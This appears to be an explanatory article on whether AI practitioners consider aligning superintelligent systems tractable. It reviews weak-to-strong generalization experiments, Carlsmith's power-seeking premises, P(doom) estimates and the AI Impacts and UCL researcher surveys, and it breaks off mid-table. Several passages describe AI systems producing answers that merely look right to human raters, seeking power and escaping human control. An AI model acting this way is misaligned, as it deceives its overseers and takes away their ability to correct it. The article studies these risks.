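# Do AI practitioners agree that aligning superintelligent systems is a tractable research goal?

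## What the question asks, and who can answer it

Superalignment is the problem of making superintelligent AI systems reliably do what people intend when people can no longer check the systems' work. A superintelligence here means an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. No such system exists yet, and nobody has a proven method for aligning one. Researchers, companies and forum users have tried to find out what the people who build and study AI think of the prospects, through surveys, polls, open letters and public argument. The answers are hard to compare because the people asking meant different things by "feasible" and asked different groups.

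### Why the checking matters

Companies align today's chatbots largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's answers, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely and poorly rated behaviour less likely. Developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict these ratings, so that they can score far more answers than people could read. Training therefore pushes the model towards answers that raters think are good, including bad answers that they mistake for good ones.

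*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, illustrates the failure with an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. A human reviewer could not tell whether the code does what the user wanted, whether the assistant is answering questions about it honestly, or whether it is safe to run. She can still rate the code, and the assistant can still be trained on her ratings, but the ratings now favour code that looks right to her, whether or not it is. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that alignment is still on "easy mode" because people can read and understand what the models produce.

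The word "superalignment" comes from OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, which announced a team on 5 July 2023 and gave it four years to solve the problem. The team has since disbanded, but researchers still use the word. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), for example, uses it for the same difficulty. In a footnote to the announcement, OpenAI wrote that solving the problem would include providing evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community. By that standard, a solution depends partly on what practitioners believe.

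### Four claims in one word

Someone who calls superalignment feasible could mean any of these:

- *Arrival*: superintelligence will come, so the question arises at all.
- *Solvable in principle*: some solution exists that people, or AI systems they can trust, could find given enough time.
- *Tractable*: research effort spent now is likely to make real progress on the problem.
- *On track*: at the present pace, researchers will solve the problem before they have to.

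The clause about trustworthy AI systems in the definition of "solvable in principle" matters because some researchers plan to have AI do much of the alignment work. In 2023, OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system that would do alignment research about as well as human specialists and take over much of the job. Leike still argues for this approach. He writes that aligning a superintelligence directly might be extremely difficult, but that people only need to build a system that is as good as they are at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it. He says they can check its work because alignment research is their own field. So a researcher may doubt that unaided humans could ever align a superintelligence and still call the problem solvable. That researcher would answer no if a pollster asked "can humans solve this?" but yes if the question were "will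 there be a solution?"

For tractability there is at least experimental evidence. Nobody can yet test humans supervising a superhuman system, so Burns and colleagues used a stand-in: a small model plays the human and a large one plays the superintelligence. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples (with mistakes), and trained the large model on those flawed labels. Then they compared the result with the same large model trained on correct labels, which served as the ceiling. Their measure is the share of the gap that the large model recovers:

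performance gap recovered = (large model with weak labels − small model) / (ceiling − small model)

If the small model gets 60% right, the ceiling is 90%, and the large model reaches 75% on the flawed labels, then the large model has recovered half the gap between the small model and the ceiling. "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" reports roughly that share on language tasks when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised the far stronger GPT-4. An extra training term that encouraged the large model to make confident predictions raised the share to nearly 80%.

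The authors concluded that the problem is tractable but that they were far from a solution. None of their methods worked in every setting, and the results were especially poor on reward modelling, the task closest to how companies actually align chatbots. The stand-in may also make the problem look easier than it is. The large models had already read plenty of human-level text before the experiment began, which could make their abilities easier to draw out than superhuman knowledge that no text contains. These findings are evidence about whether research makes progress, but they don't indicate whether that progress will come in time.

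Whether the field is on track depends on how fast alignment research is moving and how fast AI development in general is moving. A researcher who comes to expect superintelligence sooner can therefore switch from yes to no without learning anything new about alignment. Someone who thinks superintelligence will never arrive has no clear way to answer. They might say the field is on track because there is no deadline to miss, or that it isn't because they see nobody solving anything.

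Two invented respondents show how the claims come apart.

| Claim | Ines | Tomas |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Yes, probably within twenty years | Yes, but probably not before 2070 |
| Solvable in principle | Yes | Yes |
| Tractable | Yes: experiments on present models already teach us something | No: nobody knows what the systems will look like |
| On track | No: there is too little time | Yes: there are decades left, and engineers will manage once they have the real systems to study |

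AI practitioners agree on whether superalignment is solvable. They disagree on whether it deserves research money this year and on whether the world should worry about the deadline, and those who are optimistic on one of these two questions are pessimistic on the other.

### Why P(doom) does not settle it

The number that people in this debate quote most readily is P(doom), a person's stated probability that AI leads to human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. It is tempting to read a low P(doom) as confidence in alignment. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, shows what else goes into such a number. He breaks the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises:

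1. Powerful AI systems that make and carry out plans become possible and affordable.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Building systems that never seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building systems that do, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage.
5. The power-seeking grows until humanity has permanently lost control.
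6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith gives each premise a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true, then multiplies these probabilities to get the total. His total was about 5% in 2021, and he revised it to more than 10% the following year. Only the third premise is directly about how hard alignment is. The rest concern technology, money, deployment and whether people can correct a failure once it starts.

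Ines and Tomas can each estimate P(doom) by multiplying the probabilities in a shortened, three-step chain. Ines puts the chance that superintelligence arrives by 2070 at 0.9, the chance that the alignment problem is still unsolved when it does at 0.6, and the chance that this failure leads to catastrophe at only 0.2, because she trusts governments to step in. Tomas puts the chance of arrival by 2070 at 0.2. He puts the chance that alignment would still be unsolved at 0.9, because he expects such an early arrival to catch everyone unprepared, and the chance of catastrophe after that at 0.6, because he thinks politicians would probably bungle the response. Both products are 0.108, so they report the same P(doom), 11%, even though they disagree about whether the problem is tractable and whether the field is on track.

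Real answers have this structure too. In Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Paul Christiano, a co-inventor of RLHF, puts the chance of an AI takeover at something like a coin flip if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and hopes that it is much lower otherwise. The two cases differ in how people behave. Singh's *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* (September 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, but also wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to solve it. A reader who saw only the percentage might have guessed that he was fairly comfortable with the state of the research.

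### Who counts as a practitioner

"Practitioner" can mean AI researchers, who publish or work in AI generally and mostly not on alignment; alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend; or the leaders of AI laboratories. There are few alignment researchers. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026) gives an estimate of about 100 full-time researchers on catastrophic AI risk when OpenAI introduced GPT-1 and six times as many by 2025, which was still a small fraction of AI research.

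Leaders see unpublished results and decide how much computing power goes to safety. They also hire, sell and raise money, and they make their statements in those settings. OpenAI's description of superalignment as "a tractable machine learning problem" appears where the 2023 announcement invites job applications. The description may still be sincere, since the same announcement says that success is not guaranteed, but a recruiter has little reason to dwell on doubts. The groups also overlap. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote the announcement as research leaders who were about to run the alignment team themselves.

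Choosing between specialists and generalists is harder. A poll that asked only alignment researchers whether their problem is tractable would miss most people who would answer no, because few people devote a career to a problem they consider hopeless or imaginary. It would also miss researchers who left because they had become more confident. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and thinks that current strategies will be enough. The researchers who remain will therefore tend to consider the problem hard but worth attacking, which is nearly the definition of "tractable".

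So a large majority for tractability among specialists is weaker evidence than it looks. How much weaker depends on how many people stayed out of the field or left it, which a survey of current specialists can't measure. But that isn't a good reason to dismiss the specialists. They may have joined because the arguments are good, and a survey can give the same results whether their agreement comes from selection or from knowledge.

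Most AI researchers chose their field for reasons other than superalignment, so their opinion of it had less to do with that choice, though someone who expects AI to end in disaster may prefer not to build it. They also know how machine learning research goes, which is useful if OpenAI was right that superalignment is fundamentally a machine learning problem. But many of them may never have encountered the arguments about superalignment, and people who form an opinion while filling in a questionnaire rely heavily on its wording.

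Asking both groups the same question helps a little, because agreement would make it less likely that selection into the specialty explains the specialists' answers. A difference could come from what the specialists know or from who becomes a specialist. To separate the two, the pollster would need more information, such as which arguments each respondent has come across.

### What can go wrong in a survey

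A pollster usually begins with a sampling frame, the list from which she picks people to contact, such as all authors at certain conferences. Anyone not on the list cannot take part. The response rate is the share of the people contacted who answer. Non-response bias is the error that arises when those who answer differ in opinion from those who do not. It is a natural concern here because researchers who worry about superintelligence seem more likely to open an email about it.

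Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, calculate how far nonresponse can distort a survey result. Let r be the response rate and m the share of respondents who say yes. If all the nonrespondents would have said no, the true share of yes answers is m·r. If they would all have said yes, it is m·r + (1 − r). With a response rate of 20% and 70% of respondents saying yes, the true share could be anywhere from 14% to 94%. Collecting more answers at the same response rate does not narrow this range, because its width equals the share of people who don't respond.

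These are worst cases, and survey specialists disagree about how seriously to take them. In Bailey and Brick (2024), *Probability and Nonprobability Samples in Surveys*, Brick cites a series of studies that found little bias in surveys with random selection despite low response rates. Bailey is less reassured, and describes a high-quality American poll that contacted people at random but still ended up with a share of postgraduate degree holders that was 12 percentage points too high. Pollsters correct for this by giving more weight to under-represented groups, but the correction works only if, within each group, the people who answer think like the people who don't.

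Much of the evidence on alignment researchers' opinions comes from convenience samples, made up of people who were easy to reach, such as readers of a forum where the pollster posted a link. Bailey and Brick explain that these samples tend to be worse than a random mailing with few replies, because an open link lets the most eager people in the whole population select themselves, while a random mailing reaches only those who happen to be drawn.

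Even with a perfect sample, answers can change because of a question's wording rather than its content, which is called a framing effect. "Can researchers solve alignment in time?" and "Will researchers fail to solve alignment in time?" ask for the same judgement but may get different answers. Many surveys use a Likert scale, a fixed range of answers such as from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", which is quick to answer but loses information. People may choose the middle option because they have weighed the matter and find it balanced, or because they have never thought about it. Averaging the answers also treats the step from "disagree" to "neutral" as equal to the step from "agree" to "strongly agree", which nobody has established.

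Then there is plain luck in who gets picked, and for this there is a formula. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p says yes, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

In about 95 of 100 random samples, the result will fall within the margin of error of the true share. The margin is largest when opinion is evenly split, so pollsters generally quote it for that case. It is then 1.96 × √(0.25/59), or about 13 percentage points, for 59 respondents and about 9 points for 125. A 50% result from 59 randomly chosen people would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 37% to 63%. Subgroups have larger margins, such as about 18 points for 30 of the 59 people.

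This margin of error does not apply to a convenience sample. AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, restricts the margin to surveys in which every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. The formula uses only p and n, so it measures only how far a random sample is likely to differ from the population by chance. When people choose whether to take part, most of the error may come from who responds, which the formula does not cover. A poll of ten thousand volunteers from one forum would have a computed margin of one point, but its result could still be forty points away from the field's opinion. The calculation is still of some use for small polls of volunteers. Even if the 59 had been a random sample, chance alone could have moved the result by 13 points, so a majority of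 55% among them would be very weak evidence of what most of the field thinks.

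## The AI Impacts surveys of published AI researchers

The largest and longest-running survey of AI researchers is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run it four times since 2016, mostly to find out when researchers expect human-level AI and how good or bad they expect it to be. The survey has also included three questions about the alignment problem. In autumn 2023, small majorities of respondents said that the problem is at least very important and that it is harder than other problems in AI, but respondents did not generally think that working on it today is more valuable than working on something else. None of the three questions was about whether the problem can be solved.

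### Who answered

AI Impacts invites people who have recently published at leading AI venues to take its surveys. In 2022 these venues were two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 AI Impacts added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), and the number of participants rose from 738 to 2,778. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report that 15% of the people they contacted took part and that they saw no notable effect of the extra venues on opinion. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the project's reference page on that survey, describes the questions as nearly identical to the earlier ones, so differences in results between surveys are more likely to come from changes in opinion than from changes in the questions.

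AI Impacts ran the newest wave in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at the same six venues in 2023 and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It analysed 1,580 of these after removing people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts warns that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at these venues. These researchers are the most likely to build a superintelligence, if anyone does, and they see results that outsiders don't.

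Neither Portfolio's article nor AI Impacts' announcement of the wave, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, mentions the three alignment questions. This section therefore relies on the 2023 answers, although they are three years old.

To keep the 2023 survey short, Grace and colleagues gave each participant only one of several topics, chosen at random, in some parts of it. They also gave different wordings of the same question to different random groups. Such groups differ only by chance, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording must have caused the difference.

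### Three questions about getting what you ask for

Before the alignment questions, participants read a summary of an argument that the computer scientist Stuart Russell published in 2014. Its central claim is that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Suppose a hospital tells a scheduling system to make the average waiting time as short as possible. The system could lower the average by filling the calendar with quick appointments and repeatedly postponing long operations, leaving the sickest patients to wait longest. A better system would find more ways to meet the stated goal without doing what the hospital wanted, so a gap in the instructions becomes more dangerous as the system improves.

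Grace and colleagues then asked the same three questions listed in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 wave.

| Question | Answers in 2023 | Closest of the four claims |
|---|---|---|
| Does this argument point at an important problem? | 41% "very important", 13% "among the most important problems in the field" | None directly |
| How valuable is work on it today, next to work on other AI problems? | No general view that it is more valuable | Tractable, mixed with importance |
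| How hard is this problem, compared to other problems in AI? | 36% "harder", 21% "much harder" | Solvable or tractable, but only loosely |

Of the respondents, 54% called the problem at least very important and 57% called it harder or much harder than other problems. The number of people who answered each question in 2023 ranged from about 250, for forecasts of single tasks, to 2,704, for a question about the long-run effects of AI. If as few as 250 answered the alignment questions, the margin of error would be about 6 points, so the 57% would still be a majority but the 54% might not be.

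### Why "harder" does not mean "intractable"

Calling alignment harder than other problems in AI is a relative judgment, so it doesn't show how hard a researcher thinks alignment is in absolute terms. A researcher who expects most open problems in AI to be solved within five years can call alignment much harder and expect it to take fifteen. Another might consider alignment hopeless but no harder than other problems, because they think the whole field has stalled.

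Ines and Tomas, the two invented respondents, could both tick "harder", although only Ines thinks research done now can make progress. The 57% may include any mix of people like them. A problem can also be very hard to solve but quite easy to make progress on, particularly when few people have worked on it. Burns and colleagues, for example, made progress in their experiments but still thought they were far from a solution.

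The question about value comes closer to measuring views on tractability because it includes the word "today". Respondents would normally rate present alignment work above other AI research only if they thought both that the problem matters and that work now would make progress. Most thought the problem matters, so a commenter on the newsletter thezvi suggests that respondents may consider alignment intractable, either for now or by its nature.

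That would explain the pattern, but so would other beliefs. Some respondents may think the work should wait until the real systems exist. Others may find alignment valuable but consider other work, such as medical AI, just as valuable. Some may even think that alignment research is productive but that ordinary research will produce most of the solution anyway. The three questions don't distinguish between these respondents, and only some of them doubt that alignment is tractable.

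Even answers to the importance question may reflect judgements about tractability. *AI Impacts survey December 2023 edition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls it "crazy" not to place alignment among the most important problems in the field. A commenter on the post objects that a problem's importance depends on having "a reasonable attack" on it, not on its consequences. Researchers do sometimes use the word this way when they choose what to work on. A respondent who did so would have called alignment important only if they saw a way to approach it. Most respondents probably didn't read the question so narrowly, since the text they had just seen was about a danger and not a research programme. But some may have, and the percentages don't show how many.

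### Russell's problem is broader than superalignment

*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a summary of the results on LessWrong, reproduces the introduction to Russell's argument about why "highly advanced AI" might pose a risk. The phrase covers a wide range of systems. The hospital's problem could arise with ordinary scheduling software, and staff could fix it by checking the waiting list, noticing the postponed operations and changing the instructions.

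In superalignment, people can no longer check the system's work in this way. Even if the hospital wrote perfect instructions, it might be unable to tell whether the system was following them. The two problems overlap, but a person can be optimistic about one and pessimistic about the other. Someone might think that training on enormous amounts of human text has mostly taught models what people mean by their requests. She could then consider Russell's problem fairly easy but still not know how anyone would supervise a system that understands far more than its supervisors.

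Other parts of the 2023 survey are about systems closer to superintelligence. Grace and colleagues defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Each participant gave three dates or probabilities for its arrival, assuming that scientific activity continues without major disruption. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The averaged curve reached a 50% chance in 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

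The median respondent also gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of that point, and a 60% chance within thirty. In 2016 these medians were 10% and 50%, so opinion hardly changed in seven years. Published AI researchers mostly seem to accept the arrival claim, but many expect a long interval between machines that outperform human workers and machines that are vastly better. That interval would give researchers much more time to solve alignment than a sudden jump would, and they could study systems at or above human level and use them for alignment work.

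The answers about whether people will be able to check such systems are less reassuring. Only 20% of 912 respondents thought it more likely than not that users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for an AI system's choices, meaning that the system correctly explains its internal decision-making in a way people can understand. For 2043, the median respondent gave about an even chance that at least some leading systems could be trusted to explain their actions accurately. Even a few such systems would meet that standard, and 2043 is only four years before the average forecast date for high-level machine intelligence.

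These forecasts are the closest the survey comes to a judgement about whether the field is on track, and they suggest considerable doubt. They aren't conclusive, because supervisors might manage without honest explanations, for example by testing systems thoroughly or having one system check another. Respondents also expected systems that would need supervision. About 82% thought it likely or very likely that some leading systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals, which is close to what Russell warned of. Taking actions to attain power was the only one of eleven traits that the median respondent gave less than an even chance.

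### How much the missing 85% could change

Researchers at University College London, among others, have criticized the survey, and AI Impacts has replied to them. For the alignment questions, the most serious worry is non-response bias from the 85% who didn't take part. The size of this bias depends on how strongly people's opinions affected their decision to respond.

If researchers who say that alignment is harder or much harder than other problems were 1.5 times as likely to respond as everyone else, they would make up 57% of respondents but only about 47% of those invited, which is less than a majority. For example, if 1,000 researchers were invited and about 150 responded, roughly 86 of the respondents would hold this view. Those 86 would be 18% of the approximately 469 invited researchers who hold it, and the other 64 would be 12% of the 531 who do not.

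In general, if m is the share among respondents and k is how many times as likely the people with that opinion were to respond, then

true share = (m/k) / (m/k + 1 − m)

For m = 57%, this gives:

| Times as likely to respond (k) | True share who find alignment harder |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57% |
| 1.33 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 47% |
| 2 | 40% |
| 3 | 31% |

If people who don't find alignment especially hard were more likely to respond, the true share would be above 57%. The majority on importance is more fragile, since a k of 1.17 would bring the 54% down to 50%.

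Grace and colleagues looked for this kind of bias by comparing response rates across groups of invited researchers, and found that most groups responded at similar rates. In the forum discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Grace's illustrated summary of the results, Paul Christiano describes the largest differences as about 1.5 to 1, for instance between academia and industry or between junior and senior authors. He was answering a critic who worried that people concerned about AI might have been three times as likely to respond, in which case 40% of respondents would correspond to about 18% of everyone invited. Christiano considered an effect that large implausible, and said that even a twofold one would surprise him. AI Impacts had presented the survey as being about "progress in AI", so he saw no obvious reason why opinions about risk would have so strongly affected who responded.

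The neutral invitation is a good argument against the larger values in the table. The comparison of groups is weaker evidence than it sounds, because AI Impacts could compare only what it knew about people who never replied, such as where they work, and not their views on alignment. A group that responds 1.5 times as often does not bias the result if its opinions are typical. And if worried and unworried researchers are spread evenly across universities and companies, the comparison would miss even a large difference in their response rates. There is also a reason to suspect some bias. Grace and colleagues found that participants who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates of it, and such people may be more likely to answer a questionnaire about the future of AI.

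The effect seems likely to be between none and a factor of 1.5. It could go in either direction, but it more probably overstates concern. It is therefore uncertain whether most AI researchers consider alignment harder than other problems. The claim that a large minority do is much safer, since even a twofold effect would leave 40%.

Someone who rejects all such reasoning about plausible effects is left with Dominitz and Manski's worst-case range. If none of the non-respondents find alignment harder, the true share is 0.57 × 0.15, or about 9%. If all of them do, it is 85 points higher, or about 94%. Grace and colleagues point out that 15% is within the typical range for a large expert survey, and that a rate of around 10% is to be expected when a survey is sent to more than 20,000 people. Having a typical response rate doesn't narrow the range, however. At the 10% response rate of the newest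 wave, the range for any question is 90 points wide.

### How much the wording changes

Critics can only guess how much error the low response rates introduce, but Grace and colleagues could measure the effects of question wording, and some of these are very large.

Besides asking when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, they asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the second should come no later than the first, or at most a little later if people understand the words differently. In every wave, respondents have put it more than half a century later:

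| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers about tasks and occupations differ. Only the question about tasks told participants to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before answering about all occupations, participants had considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one by one, and had tried to name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may make full automation seem further away. Some people may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or may have estimated when companies would replace workers rather than when they could. According to Portfolio, the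 team behind the 2024 wave could not fully explain the difference either.

A much smaller change of wording also moved the dates. Half of the participants named the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The other half were given fixed years and estimated the chance for each. In the 2023 results, the first method put the 50% point 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. The survey team couldn't say which is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally to get the date of 2047. This makes it much harder to know whether alignment is on track, because the same population of researchers appears to allow the field until about 2040 or about 2057, depending on how the question is worded.

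The direction of change is more reliable than the dates. Even the method that produced later dates gave an earlier one in 2023 than the combined forecast had in 2022, and the combined date moved another five years closer in 2024. If respondents' views of alignment had stayed the same, their confidence that the field will solve it in time should have fallen.

For extinction risk, the differences are smaller. Grace and colleagues gave each participant one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

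| Cause in the question | Respondents in 2023 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The people asked about loss of control, in the last row, gave higher estimates than those asked about AI advances in general. This is odd, because losing control of advanced AI is only one of the ways AI advances could destroy humanity, so it can't be more probable than destruction by AI advances of every kind. The difference between the two means is about 2.7 times its standard error, which is more than chance would normally produce. Perhaps a specific story about how things go wrong is easier to imagine than "future AI advances", and so seems more likely. The wording closest to a failure of alignment drew the highest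 estimates, so a survey that asked only that question would have made researchers look more worried.

All participants also divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction given as an example of the worst. The median for the worst outcome was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. People may assign a catastrophe a lower probability when they have to take the percentage points from other outcomes.

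AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, which Grace wrote in October 2025, takes the similar medians across all four questions as a sign that the result is robust. That is fair for the claim that the median researcher sees at least a 5% chance of something like extinction, but the data are less suited to finer comparisons. In the 2024 wave the median for the general question doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to the 18.3% that Portfolio reports. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median straight from 5% to 10%.

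In the comments on thezvi, one reader takes the inconsistent answers to mean that respondents weren't taking the survey seriously and mainly expressed an emotional affiliation. Another suspects that most spent less than thirty seconds on any given question. Haste is quite possible, but the extinction figures don't prove it. Nobody saw more than one of the three wordings, so the groups could have given different answers even if each respondent was thoughtful and consistent. Changing the wording also doesn't always affect the answers. When Grace and colleagues added work on biased AI models to their examples of AI safety research, the answers about how much priority society should give to such research stayed practically the same.

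The framing of the alignment questions may also have affected the answers. Just before rating the problem's importance and difficulty, respondents read a well-known computer scientist's case for taking it seriously, which included a memorable line about getting what you ask for. Some of them had probably never thought about the problem before. If they had instead read an argument that ordinary engineering will take care of such mistakes, fewer might have called the problem very important, and even a small drop from 54% would end the majority.

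## What AI researchers worry about, and which arguments they know

AI Impacts explained the alignment problem to its respondents before asking for their opinion of it. A team at University College London (UCL) instead asked AI researchers an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", without explaining alignment first. Only 4.0% of the answers were about alignment and control and 3.4% about existential risk (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*).

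A researcher might not mention alignment because she considers it hopeless, expects it to be easy, doesn't believe that superintelligence is coming, or has never heard of the problem. These reasons have very different implications for whether researchers consider alignment tractable. A survey of how well researchers know the main arguments and long interviews with them help distinguish between these reasons.

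### An open question about worries

The UCL team used the preprint server arXiv to identify 165,226 people who had written papers posted in four AI categories between January 2020 and February 2024. It drew a random sample of 99,516 and kept the survey open from 20 June to 22 July 2024. People started 7,595 questionnaires and finished 5,318. The team analysed the 4,260 that were complete and had a ticked consent form. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started, but the answers they analysed come from about 4% of the people they invited.

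This population is broader than the one AI Impacts surveyed, because it includes scientists from other fields who use AI as a tool and social scientists who study it. About 77% of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so the survey provides little evidence about views at the companies trying to build the most powerful systems.

Of these respondents, 3,718 wrote an answer to the question about their greatest worry. The team first tried software that groups texts by topic, found it unhelpful, and sorted the answers by hand. One researcher drew up 65 categories from a tenth of the answers. After discussing these, the team settled on 51 and applied them to all the answers. Some answers were given two or three categories, so the published percentages add up to about 137%.

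The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%), so no single worry dominated. Hype (5.1%) was a more common worry than alignment.

Almost any worry will look rare, though, when answers are split into 51 categories. O'Donovan and colleagues combine malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use, and find that nearly 25% of answers mention at least one of them. The same can be done with the five categories closest to superalignment, which are "alignment and control", "existential risk", superintelligent or sentient AI (2.0%), unspecified fears that AI is unsafe (1.6%) and loss of human agency (1.0%). Together they cover between 4.0% of answers, if the categories overlap as much as possible, and 12.0%, if they don't overlap at all. Even 12.0% is a small minority, but it is several times the 3% highlighted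 in the paper's abstract.

The question measures how readily a worry comes to mind and how it ranks against other worries. Someone whose second-greatest worry is alignment doesn't count towards the 4.0%. Two people could both name alignment, one because she thinks nobody can solve it, and the other because he thinks a few hundred more researchers could solve it but nobody is hiring them. Their answers would go into the same category even though they disagree about tractability. One answer in the paper does come close to judging whether the field is on track: "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loosely defined term for AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

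### The dispute over asking for probabilities

O'Donovan and colleagues chose an open question partly because they object to surveys that ask researchers for forecasts, such as those by AI Impacts. They argue that asking AI researchers for the probability of human extinction treats them as having privileged knowledge of the future. Sociologists of technology have found reason to doubt this, since the people closest to a new technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step removed, and a single number hides that uncertainty. The pollster also chooses which catastrophe to ask about, so respondents who understand the risks of AI differently cannot say so.

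Their paper cites a reply by Katja Grace of AI Impacts to an earlier report on the same UCL survey. Grace calls the forecasts rough estimates and agrees that researchers' predictions are often inconsistent, but she gives two reasons for collecting them. First, the surveys showed that people were wrong to assume that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. If that had been true, it would have been a strong reason for the public to relax. Second, governments have to guess about the future whenever they decide whether to speed up or restrict a technology. Grace would rather have the stated guesses of thousands of fairly well-informed people than the unstated guesses of whoever is making policy.

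She also discusses an experiment that seems to support the UCL team. Participants first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and then gave their estimates as "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. Grace replies that she knows of only one study that found this effect. She adds that someone with a tiny probability in mind who felt obliged to enter a whole percentage would enter 0% or 1%, not the 5% typical in her surveys.

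Much of the rest of her reply is about sampling, where AI Impacts has the better case. It paid participants $50 each and got answers from 15% of the people it contacted in 2023, while the UCL team paid nothing and got answers from about 4%. Grace also complained that the UCL team had not explained how it chose its population and had thrown out 20% of completed questionnaires. The 2026 paper explains both. It also acknowledges that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to respond, but does not estimate how much this changed the results.

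Better sampling would not answer O'Donovan and colleagues' objection that AI Impacts asked researchers to forecast things they don't know. The objection is reasonable for exact dates and percentages, but less convincing for the broad finding that many researchers take the possibility of catastrophe seriously, because people can report what they take seriously without any special knowledge of the future.

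The two surveys also conflict less than they seem to. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction and a 95% chance that fake videos will disrupt elections could easily name the videos as her greatest worry, and her answers would be typical of both surveys.

### "Normal technology" and the missing premise

O'Donovan and colleagues, borrowing a term from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, conclude that researchers mostly see AI as "normal technology". They mean that researchers worry mainly about how people deploy AI and what harm results, and do not regard AI as a potential superintelligence.

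People who hold this view reject the premise that there will be a superintelligence to align, which is different from concluding that superalignment is infeasible. Their answer, whether yes or no, therefore wouldn't show how promising they think alignment research is.

It is less clear that most of the UCL respondents hold this view. Among them, 51% agreed or strongly agreed that AGI is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. The team didn't define AGI, so respondents may have had quite different systems in mind, but at least some of them seem to expect more than a "normal technology". Only 5% of the believers in AGI named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of the non-believers, so hardly any of the researchers who accept something like the arrival claim put alignment first. The others may think that AGI is a long way off or will be easy to control, or that the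 people who own it are the greater danger. One respondent was worried about how people use much less intelligent systems for their own benefit, rather than about a superintelligence that had "gone rogue".

O'Donovan and colleagues also report a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), in which 76% considered it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. People who hold this view may still expect AGI by another route. The view matters for tractability because a researcher who expects future systems to work very differently has reason to doubt that alignment experiments on today's models will be useful. In another question, 77% prioritized AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23% prioritized the direct pursuit of AGI.

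### How well researchers know the arguments

If AI researchers rarely think of alignment, it may be because they know little about it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people with machine learning experience how familiar they were with four ideas from AI safety.

| Idea | Meaning | Never heard of it or only heard of it | Know it well or a fair amount |
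|---|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | Making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than they are | 58% | 23% |
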